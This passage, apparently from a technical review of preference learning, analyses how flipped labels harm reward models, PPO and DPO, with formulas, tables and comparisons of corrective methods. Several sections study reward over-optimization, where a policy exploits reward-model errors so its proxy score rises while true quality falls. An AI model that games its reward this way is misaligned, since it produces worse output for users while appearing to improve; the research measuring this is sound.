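Normalization also can't separate real differences in quality from errors in the scores. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors then make up 20% of the variance in the scores. If label noise halves the part that reflects quality and leaves the errors unchanged, their share rises to 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the rewards' scale, but half their variance is still error. With GRPO, the problem is worst on prompts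 where all the sampled responses are equally good, because any differences in score are then errors, and normalization scales them up to a standard deviation of 1.

Raw margins are also hard to compare between reward models because the scale of rewards is adjustable. In a test without flipped labels, Afsharrad and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's mistakes on RewardBench had an average margin of 3.8, compared with 0.5 for their own model. They argue that the smaller margin makes their model safer for reinforcement learning. Their model also made fewer mistakes, 282 against 433. However, some of the difference in margins may reflect a smaller reward scale, and normalization would remove that part.

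### When more optimization makes the output worse

Errors do more harm when they consistently favor a particular kind of response. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses ramble for pages and the reward model gives them its highest scores. Such responses appear in only about 2% of random pairs, so they can lower ranking accuracy by at most about two points. Best-of-4 selection would pick one for 4% of prompts, and best-of-64 for 47%. PPO can raise these rates further because it trains the policy to write more of them.

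Researchers call this over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it by using one reward model as the true standard and training others on its labels. As a policy moved away from the reference policy, its true reward first rose and then fell, while the trained reward model's score went on rising. For best-of-N selection, Gao and colleagues described the true reward as

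true reward = d(g − hd), with d = √KL,

where g is the initial rate of improvement and h measures how quickly over-optimization sets in. The reward peaks at g²/(4h), when d = g/(2h). If label noise halved g and left h unchanged, the best achievable gain would fall to a quarter and the policy would reach it at a quarter of the KL divergence. A developer who kept the old stopping point would go too far.

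A stronger KL penalty may not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't measurably improve the true reward a policy reached at a given KL divergence. Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in these methods.

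Random flips can cause consistent errors even though they favor no particular kind of response. One way is for most of the labels on a rare style to be flipped by chance. In the earlier example, with a 20% flip rate, five unanimous labels against answers in verse had a 6% chance of becoming a majority in favor. Across 100 equally rare styles, about six would end up with mostly wrong labels. A reward model that learns those labels will overrate those styles every time it scores them.

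Noise also gives existing biases more influence by weakening the signal that competes with them. Wu found that the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate. At 50%, the scores were tiny, but their order followed length more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Normalizing those scores would give the policy a clear incentive to write longer answers, although the labels contained no preference for length.

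These persistent errors differ from noise that a researcher adds anew each time a model scores a response. If a response's reward is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors average out over many samples. According to Wu, *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) proves that corrupted rewards weaken GRPO's learning signal and lead to a worse policy. A weaker signal alone would act like a larger β, but a reward model that always overrates the same responses can lead the policy toward them.

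### Reinforcement learning with noisy reward models

Experiments that run reinforcement learning against noisy reward models generally find lower quality and over-optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on labels flipped at rates of 25% and 35%. Policies trained against a single reward model clearly over-optimized. Combining several reward models improved results at both flip rates. At 25%, with a light KL penalty, PPO remained stable for 10,000 steps.

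Combining models helped, which suggests that many of the harmful errors differed between models. Reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds may disagree about which unusual responses are good, and a cautious combination can score those responses lower. Combining models can't remove an error that all of them learned from the labels.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several reinforcement-learning algorithms with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model. Adding 15% label noise to the reward model's training data lowered the true reward for every algorithm, though the paper's own method for limiting over-optimization still did best. In a separate human evaluation, ordinary PPO had improved the policy by step 79 but made it much worse by step 158, while the reward model's score kept rising.

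Existing label errors in public datasets can also destabilize PPO. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins. The average contradicted the label for about a quarter of the training pairs. They also averaged the margins on validation pairs and had GPT-4 relabel those pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins but 96% of the 500 with the highest, so many of the contradicted labels were probably wrong.

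They then trained new reward models after reversing or softening the suspect labels, and ran PPO without a KL penalty to see the effect of each reward model more clearly. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's KL divergence rose quickly and erratically late in training, whereas with the new ones it rose steadily. GPT-4 also judged the resulting policies clearly less harmful, although their helpfulness improved less.

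Ranking accuracy on the original validation set would have led developers to choose the wrong reward model. The ordinary model scored higher there than the models trained on repaired labels, because the validation set contained the same kinds of errors as the training set. On pairs relabeled by GPT-4, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated during training, while the models trained on repaired labels were more stable and more accurate overall.

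## DPO trained on flipped labels

A DPO policy has no separate reward model to test, so most studies of DPO on flipped labels judge the text the policy writes. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give the clearest recent figures in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with β set to 0.01 and three random seeds per flip rate. They used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare the policies' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO policies trained on the original labels for two epochs (passes over the data). A win rate of 50% means a policy does as well as this clean-label DPO.

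After two epochs, DPO won 45.9% of comparisons at a 10% flip rate, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. Most of this decline seems to come from a reduction in the effective amount of training. DPO's implicit rewards start at zero, so every label starts with a weight of 0.50 and each flipped label cancels a correct one. At a 30% flip rate, every 100 labels include 70 correct and 30 flipped ones, a net of 40 correct labels, so one epoch trains the model about as much as 0.4 epochs on clean labels. The table lists all eight DPO results in order of this measure, the number of epochs times 1−2ε, where ε is the flip rate.

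| Epochs | Flip rate | Equivalent clean epochs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0% |

The win rate rises steadily down the table, and the two runs equivalent to 0.8 clean epochs differ by less than a point. Random errors already in UltraFeedback wouldn't change the pattern, because they shrink the surplus by the same factor at every flip rate. But these policies were still improving when training stopped, so the pattern may not hold for longer runs.

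The results for the corrected losses fit this account. While the margins are close to zero, rDPO and cDPO only multiply every label's weight by a constant, which AdamW largely cancels because it divides its steps by the gradient's usual size. After one epoch, both methods were within a point of ordinary DPO at every flip rate, even though both used the true flip rate. After two epochs, rDPO was 3.5 to 5.5 points ahead of ordinary DPO and cDPO was 2 to 5 points behind it.

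Two newer methods did not get worse as the flip rate rose. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, lowers a pair's weight when the policy contradicts its label. PLC-DPO, from Cho, Ahn and Yun (*PLC-DPO*, August 2026), mixes the DPO loss with one for the reversed label and one for a tie. Both had win rates of about 53% to 55% at flip rates from 10% to 30%, better than DPO trained on clean labels.

Finding the flipped labels can't explain all of that. After one epoch on unflipped labels, the two methods scored 48.8% and 48.5%, compared with 37.8% for DPO. That lead is almost as large as the gain from DPO's second epoch. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Luo and colleagues also calculated that PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over correct and flipped labels. Cho and colleagues found better targeting in their own runs. At a 20% flip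 rate, the average weight for reversing a label was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others.

The noise experiments measure ordinary DPO only indirectly. One compared policies trained for one epoch against DPO trained on clean labels, but did not include DPO trained on flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 61.9%, while several other modified versions of DPO had win rates between 27% and 39%. Because the experiment used only 80 prompts, sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 5 points.

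The other experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and compared PLC-DPO with DPO trained on the same flipped labels. On the Nectar dataset, PLC-DPO won 50.0% of comparisons against DPO without flips, 56.5% at a 20% flip rate and 72.3% at 30%. If PLC-DPO kept its clean-label quality, DPO at a 30% flip rate would win about 28% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, somewhat below Luo and colleagues' 34.5%. If PLC-DPO also got worse, DPO's win rate would be even lower.

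### The 30-point fall

Some papers still cite an older, much steeper estimate. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), for example, write in *ROPO* that ten more points of noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30 points. They cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who found losses of 20 to 30 points only at flip rates above 40%. Below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points.

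Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a fine-tuned T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, with β set to 0.5. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, and used them both to label pairs of the starting model's responses and to compare that model's responses with the DPO policy's. The DPO policy still won more than half of the comparisons when 45% of the training labels were wrong. At 50%, it did slightly worse than the starting model.

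The curve would also be steep near 50% flips for an explicit reward model. Going from 10% to 20% flips reduces the surplus of correct over flipped labels from 80 per hundred to 60, while going from 40% to 50% removes the last 20. By the 1/(1−2ε)² rule, the number of pairs needed to match clean data quadruples between 40% and 45%. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which response is preferred, so neither method can learn preferences from them.

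Gao and colleagues also tested errors that fall more often on close pairs, and found about the same harm as from random flips at the same overall rate. This supports using random flips in experiments, but it seems to conflict with Wu's finding that flips on close pairs did far more damage to a reward model's margins. Gao measured win rates and Wu measured margins, so both results may be right.

Liang and colleagues found a much smaller effect of flipped labels in their own DPO experiments than the figure they quote. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, except on TL;DR, where it compared them with the dataset's chosen summaries.

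| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

At a 40% flip rate, the drops range from 4 points to almost 22. Both models dropped most on summaries, as in Zhang and colleagues' DPO experiments. The 90.6% in the first row comes from a published model that Liang and colleagues didn't train, so the drop in that row may partly reflect other differences in training.

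### Before the network memorizes

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a guarantee for early training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In the paper's model, a network represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Prompts that call for answer A cluster around one direction and those that call for answer B around another, and γ measures how tight the clusters are. The risk is the share of new prompts on which the policy's reward margin has the wrong sign.

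Suppose that the clusters are far enough apart and that random flips strike N training labels at rate ε. Then, with high probability,

risk ≤ c × exp(−dγ²/(5(2+γ))), provided that ε ≤ 1/2 − C × (2+γ)/γ × √(log N/N),

where c and C are constants. The flip rate appears only in the condition, so the guarantee holds in full up to a threshold below 50%. Tighter clusters and more data move the threshold closer to 50%. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1−2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on ε as in the linear theory.

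Low flip rates have little effect because flipped labels cancel only some of the correct ones. The first training steps move the policy along an average of the labeled representations. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the length of this average by 1−2ε but, apart from sampling error, doesn't change its direction. The policy learns the wrong direction only if the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√N, is as large as the shortened average. As ε approaches 50%, the expected risk rises almost linearly toward one half.

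Im and Li extend the result to uncertain labelers, who choose the better response with probability σ(reward difference/ω). A larger ω makes their choices more random, and errors are most common when the two rewards are close. The guarantee still holds if ε is replaced by a matching flip rate, up to corrections of order 1/d. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the kind of noise matters less than the amount.

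To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express particular behaviors, raising the flip rate in steps from 0% to 50%. Accuracy was more robust to flips for "willingness to make acausal trades", which the model represents as two well-separated clusters, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", whose clusters are closer together. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both behaviors better and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated fewer. DPO, IPO and SLiC showed similar trends, as we might expect if early training determines the outcome, because each of these losses weights all labels equally at a margin of zero. The experiments measure accuracy on a simple choice and don't show how flips affect longer responses.

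The theorem doesn't cover what happens once the weights become unequal. Recall the ten similar pairs, two of them with flipped labels, where each update moves all ten margins by a and the pair's own margin by a further b. If the policy gives the better response a probability p on every pair, right labels have weight 1−p and flipped ones p. A mislabeled pair's margin then keeps moving in the right direction as long as

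8a(1−p) > (2a + b)p, or p < 8a/(10a + b).

When b equals a, flipped labels only slow learning until p reaches 0.73. Past this turning point, the network begins to memorize, fitting the wrong label on the mislabeled pair. The turning point drops to 0.62 when b is 3a, and memorization begins with the first step when b is 6a. With 100 similar pairs and b equal to 6a, the turning point is 0.75. These values are a little too high because correctly labeled pairs progress slightly ahead of mislabeled ones and lose weight sooner.

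Liang and colleagues' results on TL;DR show that training too long on flipped labels lowers win rates. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without added flips, a second epoch raised Llama's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. The earlier table gives first-epoch scores for 20% flips, so it understates the harm to a policy trained for all three epochs.

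DPO's losses on individual pairs are consistent with memorization. Liang and colleagues found that the losses had similar distributions for correct and flipped labels, and that the gap between them narrowed during training. Of the 20% of pairs with the highest DPO loss, about 34% had flipped labels. With their own method, ROPO, the figure was 60%.

Correct and flipped labels can be easier to tell apart after a single epoch. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch along with a small network that weights each pair using only the implicit rewards of its two responses. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On Anthropic's HH dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the implicit rewards hardly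 separated the two groups.

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the second epoch raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 64.7% to 66.7% with the original labels, but lowered it from 65.7% to 64.8% at a 20% flip rate. The win rate improved in both cases. Some memorization may have begun while the policy's text was still improving.

### β as protection

DPO's only built-in regularizer is β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which limits the damage from wrong labels and the benefit of correct ones equally. A larger β helps overall only where the reference policy is more reliable than what the network has learned from the labels.

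With plain gradient descent, a smaller β makes the margins grow more slowly, which delays memorization. Im and Li's theorem covers a number of steps proportional to 1/β², and that number also grows as the learning rate falls. The very small β in Luo and colleagues' experiment may be one reason why flipping labels had an effect so similar to shorter training.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, give a different reason to lower β. They distinguish flipped labels from poor text in the data used to fine-tune the reference policy. If the reference is poor, the best policy may be far away from it. They use the relation

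best β = √(V/(2η)),

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy and η is the distance the policy may move. A larger distance therefore calls for a smaller β. They fine-tuned reference models on increasing shares of rejected responses from HH, leaving the preference pairs unchanged, and the best β fell as the share rose.

In Wu and colleagues' film-review experiment, DPO trained with 40% of labels flipped stayed well below its clean-label performance even at lower β. A smaller β can offset smaller margins, but it can't correct rankings that the network has learned wrongly. Gao and colleagues found that raising β also failed to reduce the harm and sometimes made results worse, as did a higher dropout rate, another common defense against overfitting.

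Wu and colleagues therefore changed the loss. Their method, Dr. DPO, multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), where m is the reward margin and β′ is a new setting, and then rescales the weights. If β′ = 1 and the policy already gives the better response a probability of 0.90, a correct label has a weight of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 before rescaling, and a flipped label has the same weight, 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. One flipped label then offsets one correct label, instead of nine as in standard DPO. ROPO's loss includes a term with the same weighting.

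However, real disagreement gets the same treatment, so the policy moves toward certainty even when many of the outvoted labelers sincerely held the preferences they reported. Liang and colleagues keep part of the ordinary DPO loss for this reason, noting that softer preferences might avoid discrimination against minorities.

The evidence for Dr. DPO is also mixed. Qu and colleagues found that it beat DPO trained on the same labels at every flip rate from 20% to 40%. In Cho and colleagues' test with 80 prompts, its score fell from 51.3% at a 5% flip rate to 33.8% at 30%.

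### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO and similar methods can over-optimize even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and found consistent over-optimization at different limits on the KL divergence. This is probably because these losses don't directly limit how much probability moves to responses outside the data.

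Flipped labels can make over-optimization harder to see. Wu and colleagues found that flipping 10% or 30% of labels slowed the growth of DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy over one epoch. If training on clean labels has already gone too far, this slowdown can act like early stopping and make the noise look less harmful than it is. If training is too short, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the slowdown may account for much of the lower win rate.

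A decline during training may also have causes other than memorizing wrong labels. Cho and colleagues trained with several methods on HH-RLHF, and all of them eventually got worse. They attribute this to the dataset's old responses, which are worse than what the starting model could write. Liang and colleagues' epoch results are stronger evidence that flips cause harm, because Llama improved in its second epoch when they added no flips.

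### Win rates and ranking accuracy

Even among these studies, win rates aren't on a common scale:

| Study | DPO training | Judge | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1 or 2 epochs | Reward model | Clean-label DPO, 2 epochs |
| Cho and colleagues | 1 epoch | Reward model | DPO on clean labels or on the same flipped labels |
| Qu and colleagues | 1 epoch | GPT-5.1 | DPO on the same flipped labels |
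| Liang and colleagues | Up to 3 epochs | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 or chosen summaries |
| Gao and colleagues | Not reported | Reward model | The model before DPO |

The choice of opponent alone can halve the measured drop in win rate. If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model and a policy trained on clean labels beats a weak opponent 90% of the time, a policy trained on noisy labels that wins 34.5% of the time against the clean one would still beat the weak opponent 83% of the time. The drop is 15.5 points from an even 50% when the two policies are compared directly, but only 7 points when each is compared with the weak opponent.

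Win rates also depend on the judge and on how ties are counted. For a 7-billion-parameter PLC-DPO policy trained without added flips, the Skywork reward model gave a win rate of 76.9% over DPO on 80 prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 61.3% for the same responses. Qu and colleagues count only outright wins, so they report a win rate of 45.4% for rDPO against DPO on TL;DR at a 20% flip rate, although rDPO lost only 12.5% of the comparisons and tied the rest. Counting ties as half a win raises its win rate to 66.4%.

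Setting these win rates against a reward model's ranking accuracy is worse still, because the two measures can move in opposite directions for the same policy. Luo and colleagues report both after two epochs:

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO | 30% | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 30% | 66.9% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 30% | 64.3% | 40.0% |
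| PLC-DPO | 30% | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 30% | 61.2% | 55.1% |

DPO lost 1.4 points of accuracy but 15.5 points of win rate. At a 30% flip rate, cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. A reward model that loses four or five points of accuracy from the same flips could therefore lead to a better or worse policy than DPO's.

A fair comparison should score both pipelines' outputs with the same measure. The setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* would work for both, with a fixed "gold" reward model that provides the labels and later scores the policies. Researchers could flip the same gold labels for each pipeline, start from the same reference policy, and run the two-stage pipeline through PPO. They could then plot gold reward against KL divergence from the reference policy for clean and flipped labels. The drop in gold reward at a given divergence would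 be in the same units for DPO and PPO, and it wouldn't depend on which pipeline moves away from the reference policy faster. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did part of this on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold standard, but they compared average rewards without matching the policies' KL divergence.

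## Experiments that change one component at a time

Unlike DPO, the two-stage pipeline computes the reward through a separate output layer, gives the policy graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels, and trains the policy on fresh responses. If the two methods react differently to label noise, any of these differences could be the cause. Some experiments change only one or two of them, but most use existing datasets without adding errors, so applying their results to label noise requires a further inference.

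### The same data with two forms of reward

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards on three datasets without flipping any labels, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as the explicit one but scored an average of 3 points lower on datasets it had not trained on. The explicit reward also did better when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the language model that wrote the responses.

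The gap on familiar data was small enough that differences in training settings could mask it. Tuning both methods on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter model gave accuracies from 78.1% to 80.5% for DPO over twelve settings, and from 80.0% to 81.4% for the reward model over six. With the best settings for each, the reward model led by less than a percentage point.

The explicit model's lead on unfamiliar data may be linked to label noise. It averaged 3.8 points after training on HH-RLHF, 2.6 after UltraFeedback and 2.0 after Chatbot Arena conversations. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 20% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. But the three datasets also differ in size, topic and labelers, so the order could have other causes.

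The explicit model wasn't always more accurate. After training on Arena, the 2-billion-parameter model's implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model on RewardBench (60.1% to 56.3%) and slightly more accurate on UltraFeedback and Nectar.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap, also without corrupting labels. They first tested a common explanation, that DPO is harder because its model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They used the task of recognizing Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%, although the language model behind the implicit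 reward never produced a correct route.

Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward also did not eliminate the gap, nor did training the explicit model on every token of a response instead of only the last, so neither difference explains it.

### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how each reward generalizes from one response to another. A language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of these numbers. If training changes only the weights, a step on one preference pair changes the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′ by

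η(1 − σ(m)) × h(x′, y′)·[h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)].

Here h is the hidden representation, m is the pair's reward margin and η is the learning rate. The reward of y′ rises if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's, even if y′ and the chosen response have no words in common.

DPO's implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. In the simplest case, every response is a single token, and the model has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If "Yes" is preferred to "No" in a training pair, the DPO margin depends on the log-odds between these two tokens, so a training step changes only their weights and leaves the odds of "Sure" against "Nope" unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts, while an explicit reward model can rank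 those tokens correctly if their representations reflect their meaning.

With longer responses, training on one wording can change the probability of another in the wrong direction. The effect of a training step on a new response is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Matching tokens raise the new response's probability along with the chosen response's. Different tokens that would fit equally well in the same place can lower it, because making one way of agreeing more likely leaves less probability for the others.

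To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which they marked as chosen, and four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the implicit rewards almost always ranked the paraphrases backwards.

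The effect was weaker in realistic training. The table gives average ranking accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
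| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the third row, the implicit reward generalizes better, by almost 10 points. Razin and colleagues do not determine why, and the result may not be stable. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench's reasoning tasks (math and code). Their implicit reward scored 71.7%, close to the figure in the table, but their explicit reward model scored 83.0%.

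### From new wordings to wrong labels

This mechanism is one reason wrong labels might hurt DPO more. In the earlier example, ten pairs each set a polite answer against a rude one, and two of them had flipped labels. A training step on one pair moves the margins of all similar pairs by a, and that pair's own margin by a further b. If b equals a and updates are shared according to meaning, as in an explicit model, the eight correct labels at first raise a mislabeled pair's margin by 8a and the two flipped labels lower it by 3a, so the margin moves in the right direction.

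Now suppose sharing depends on wording, and only one other pair, correctly labeled, has wording similar to the mislabeled pair's. That pair raises the margin by a, while the flipped label lowers it by 2a, so the network begins to memorize the wrong label from the first step.

If similar pairs also use the same words, DPO should average out flipped labels much better. This may be one reason DPO performed well despite flips in Im and Li's theory and experiments, where the answers came from a small fixed set. Long responses fall in between, since they share many common words even when their points are worded differently.

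Sharing by meaning can also do harm. If labelers regularly mistake confident answers for correct ones, an explicit reward model may learn to reward confidence however it is worded, while an implicit reward might learn to favor only certain confident phrases. An explicit model therefore protects best against scattered errors that are outnumbered by correct labels, but it may spread systematic errors.

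The experiments with flipped labels only partly fit the mechanism. Reliance on wording could explain why Kong and colleagues' reward model beat DPO by 33 points at a 40% flip rate. But the unbiased loss closed that gap without changing the form of the reward, so reliance on wording can't have prevented DPO from averaging out the errors. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because at the same flip rate DPO's win rate fell only 2.6 points more than that of their explicit reward models. That difference is small compared with the 10.6-point gap without added flips in the first row of the table. In an experiment without a clean baseline, worse generalization can easily look like greater sensitivity to noise.

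The paraphrase experiment would be a good direct test. Researchers could train both kinds of reward on many wordings of the same opinions, flip some of the labels, and count how many mislabeled training pairs each reward still ranks correctly.

### A reward model's scores as the policy's targets

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* changes what the policy learns from. After training an explicit reward model, the method fits the policy to that model's scores for the same pairs, using

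distillation loss = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)²,

where m is DPO's margin between y₁ and y₂. Swapping the two responses reverses both the difference in reward and the margin, so the loss stays the same and the label plays no direct part in this stage.

Whether distillation corrects a wrong label therefore depends on the reward model. In the example with polite answers, a model with one shared weight ranks all ten pairs correctly, so distillation moves the policy toward politeness on every prompt, including the two with flipped labels. If the reward model has memorized those two labels instead, the policy learns the same mistakes. Distillation also doesn't restore preferences that noise has compressed, because the reward model's scores are compressed too.

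IPO is equivalent, up to a rescaling of β, to distillation with the reward fixed at 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Its target is therefore also finite, but the label alone decides which response the target favors. If distillation with a learned reward model beats IPO, the finite target can't be the whole reason.

For the paper's main experiment, the team trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and relabeled every pair with it. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full data. Every label was still correct by the standard of the oracle, which later judged the policies, but the selection gave a false impression of how much length mattered.

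Distillation beat DPO and IPO both when the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs and when it won in more than 60%. All the reward models and policies started from the same small language model, so the reward model's size can't explain this. Shorter training probably can't either, because the reward models saw each pair about six times and the policies about five. A version of DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but no reward model, did no better than the distillation methods, so the reward model's scores themselves seem to have mattered.

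The team trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. Used as a set, the models worked best when the data favored short summaries, and the policy often followed a reward model whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's own training data. This approach depended on knowing in advance that length was the problem. Combining checkpoints from a single training run instead gave no gain.

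These results apply more to systematic labeling errors than to random flips, because a selection that favors short summaries resembles the choices of labelers who habitually prefer them. Random flips don't favor any particular kind of summary.

The paper's other test is closer to ordinary label noise. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, where many human labels are probably wrong already, distillation from a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons and tied the rest. If a reward model averaged out many more of these errors than DPO does, the distilled policy should have won more often. The equal win rates are therefore evidence against a large protective effect from the reward model, although the errors may be of a kind that both methods learn.

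### Fresh responses with a reward model's labels

In distillation, the policy still trains on the original responses. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, replaced both the responses and the labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two responses, and its choices matched the human label on 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs. They then compared three training sets for DPO: the original human-labeled pairs, pairs of fresh responses from the starting model, and pairs of fresh responses that had first been filtered. This preference model labeled the second and third sets.

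The filter, called rejection sampling, starts with 64 responses to a prompt and keeps eight. It accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score among the remaining candidates. At β = 0.5, a response that scores 1 below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance each time the filter tests it. The accepted responses resemble responses from the best policy for this reward.

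The first four rows of the table give win rates against a reference response, as judged by a language model. The last two show how often people picked each policy's response as the best of the three.

| Test | Original pairs | Fresh responses | Filtered fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770M policy | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Summaries, 11B policy | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Dialogue, 770M policy | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
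| Dialogue, 11B policy | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |
| Summaries, human choice | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| Dialogue, human choice | 15% | 22% | 31% |

Liu and colleagues didn't corrupt any labels or train on the original responses with new labels. Moving from the first column to the second therefore changes the responses, the prompts and the labeler together. The combined change raised the win rate on dialogue by at least 14 points, but for summaries, people preferred the policy trained on the original pairs.

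The change from the second column to the third is easier to interpret because the labeler stays the same. Filtering improved every result, and by a large margin when people judged the summaries. Here the reward model helps by selecting which responses the policy learns from, not by correcting labels.

Label noise would weaken this filter. A 20% flip rate shrinks a reward difference of 1 to 0.57, by the formula for random flips, and the chance of accepting the weaker response at β = 0.5 rises from 14% to 32%. Developers could lower β to compensate, but they would then rely more on scores that may be wrong. Even without added noise, Liu and colleagues got their best results at β = 0.5. Setting β to 0, which keeps only the highest-scoring responses, worked less well.

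Lin and colleagues' experiment with repeated rounds of DPO separates the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the labeler. Two extra rounds on fresh responses raised the win rate against GPT-4 by 1.0 point when DPO's implicit reward labeled them and by 3.8 points when an explicit reward model did, so most of the larger gain came from the better labeler. The experiment used one small model and data without flipped labels, but it is the clearest evidence that the form of the reward can affect the final text.

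### A probe trained on 500 labels

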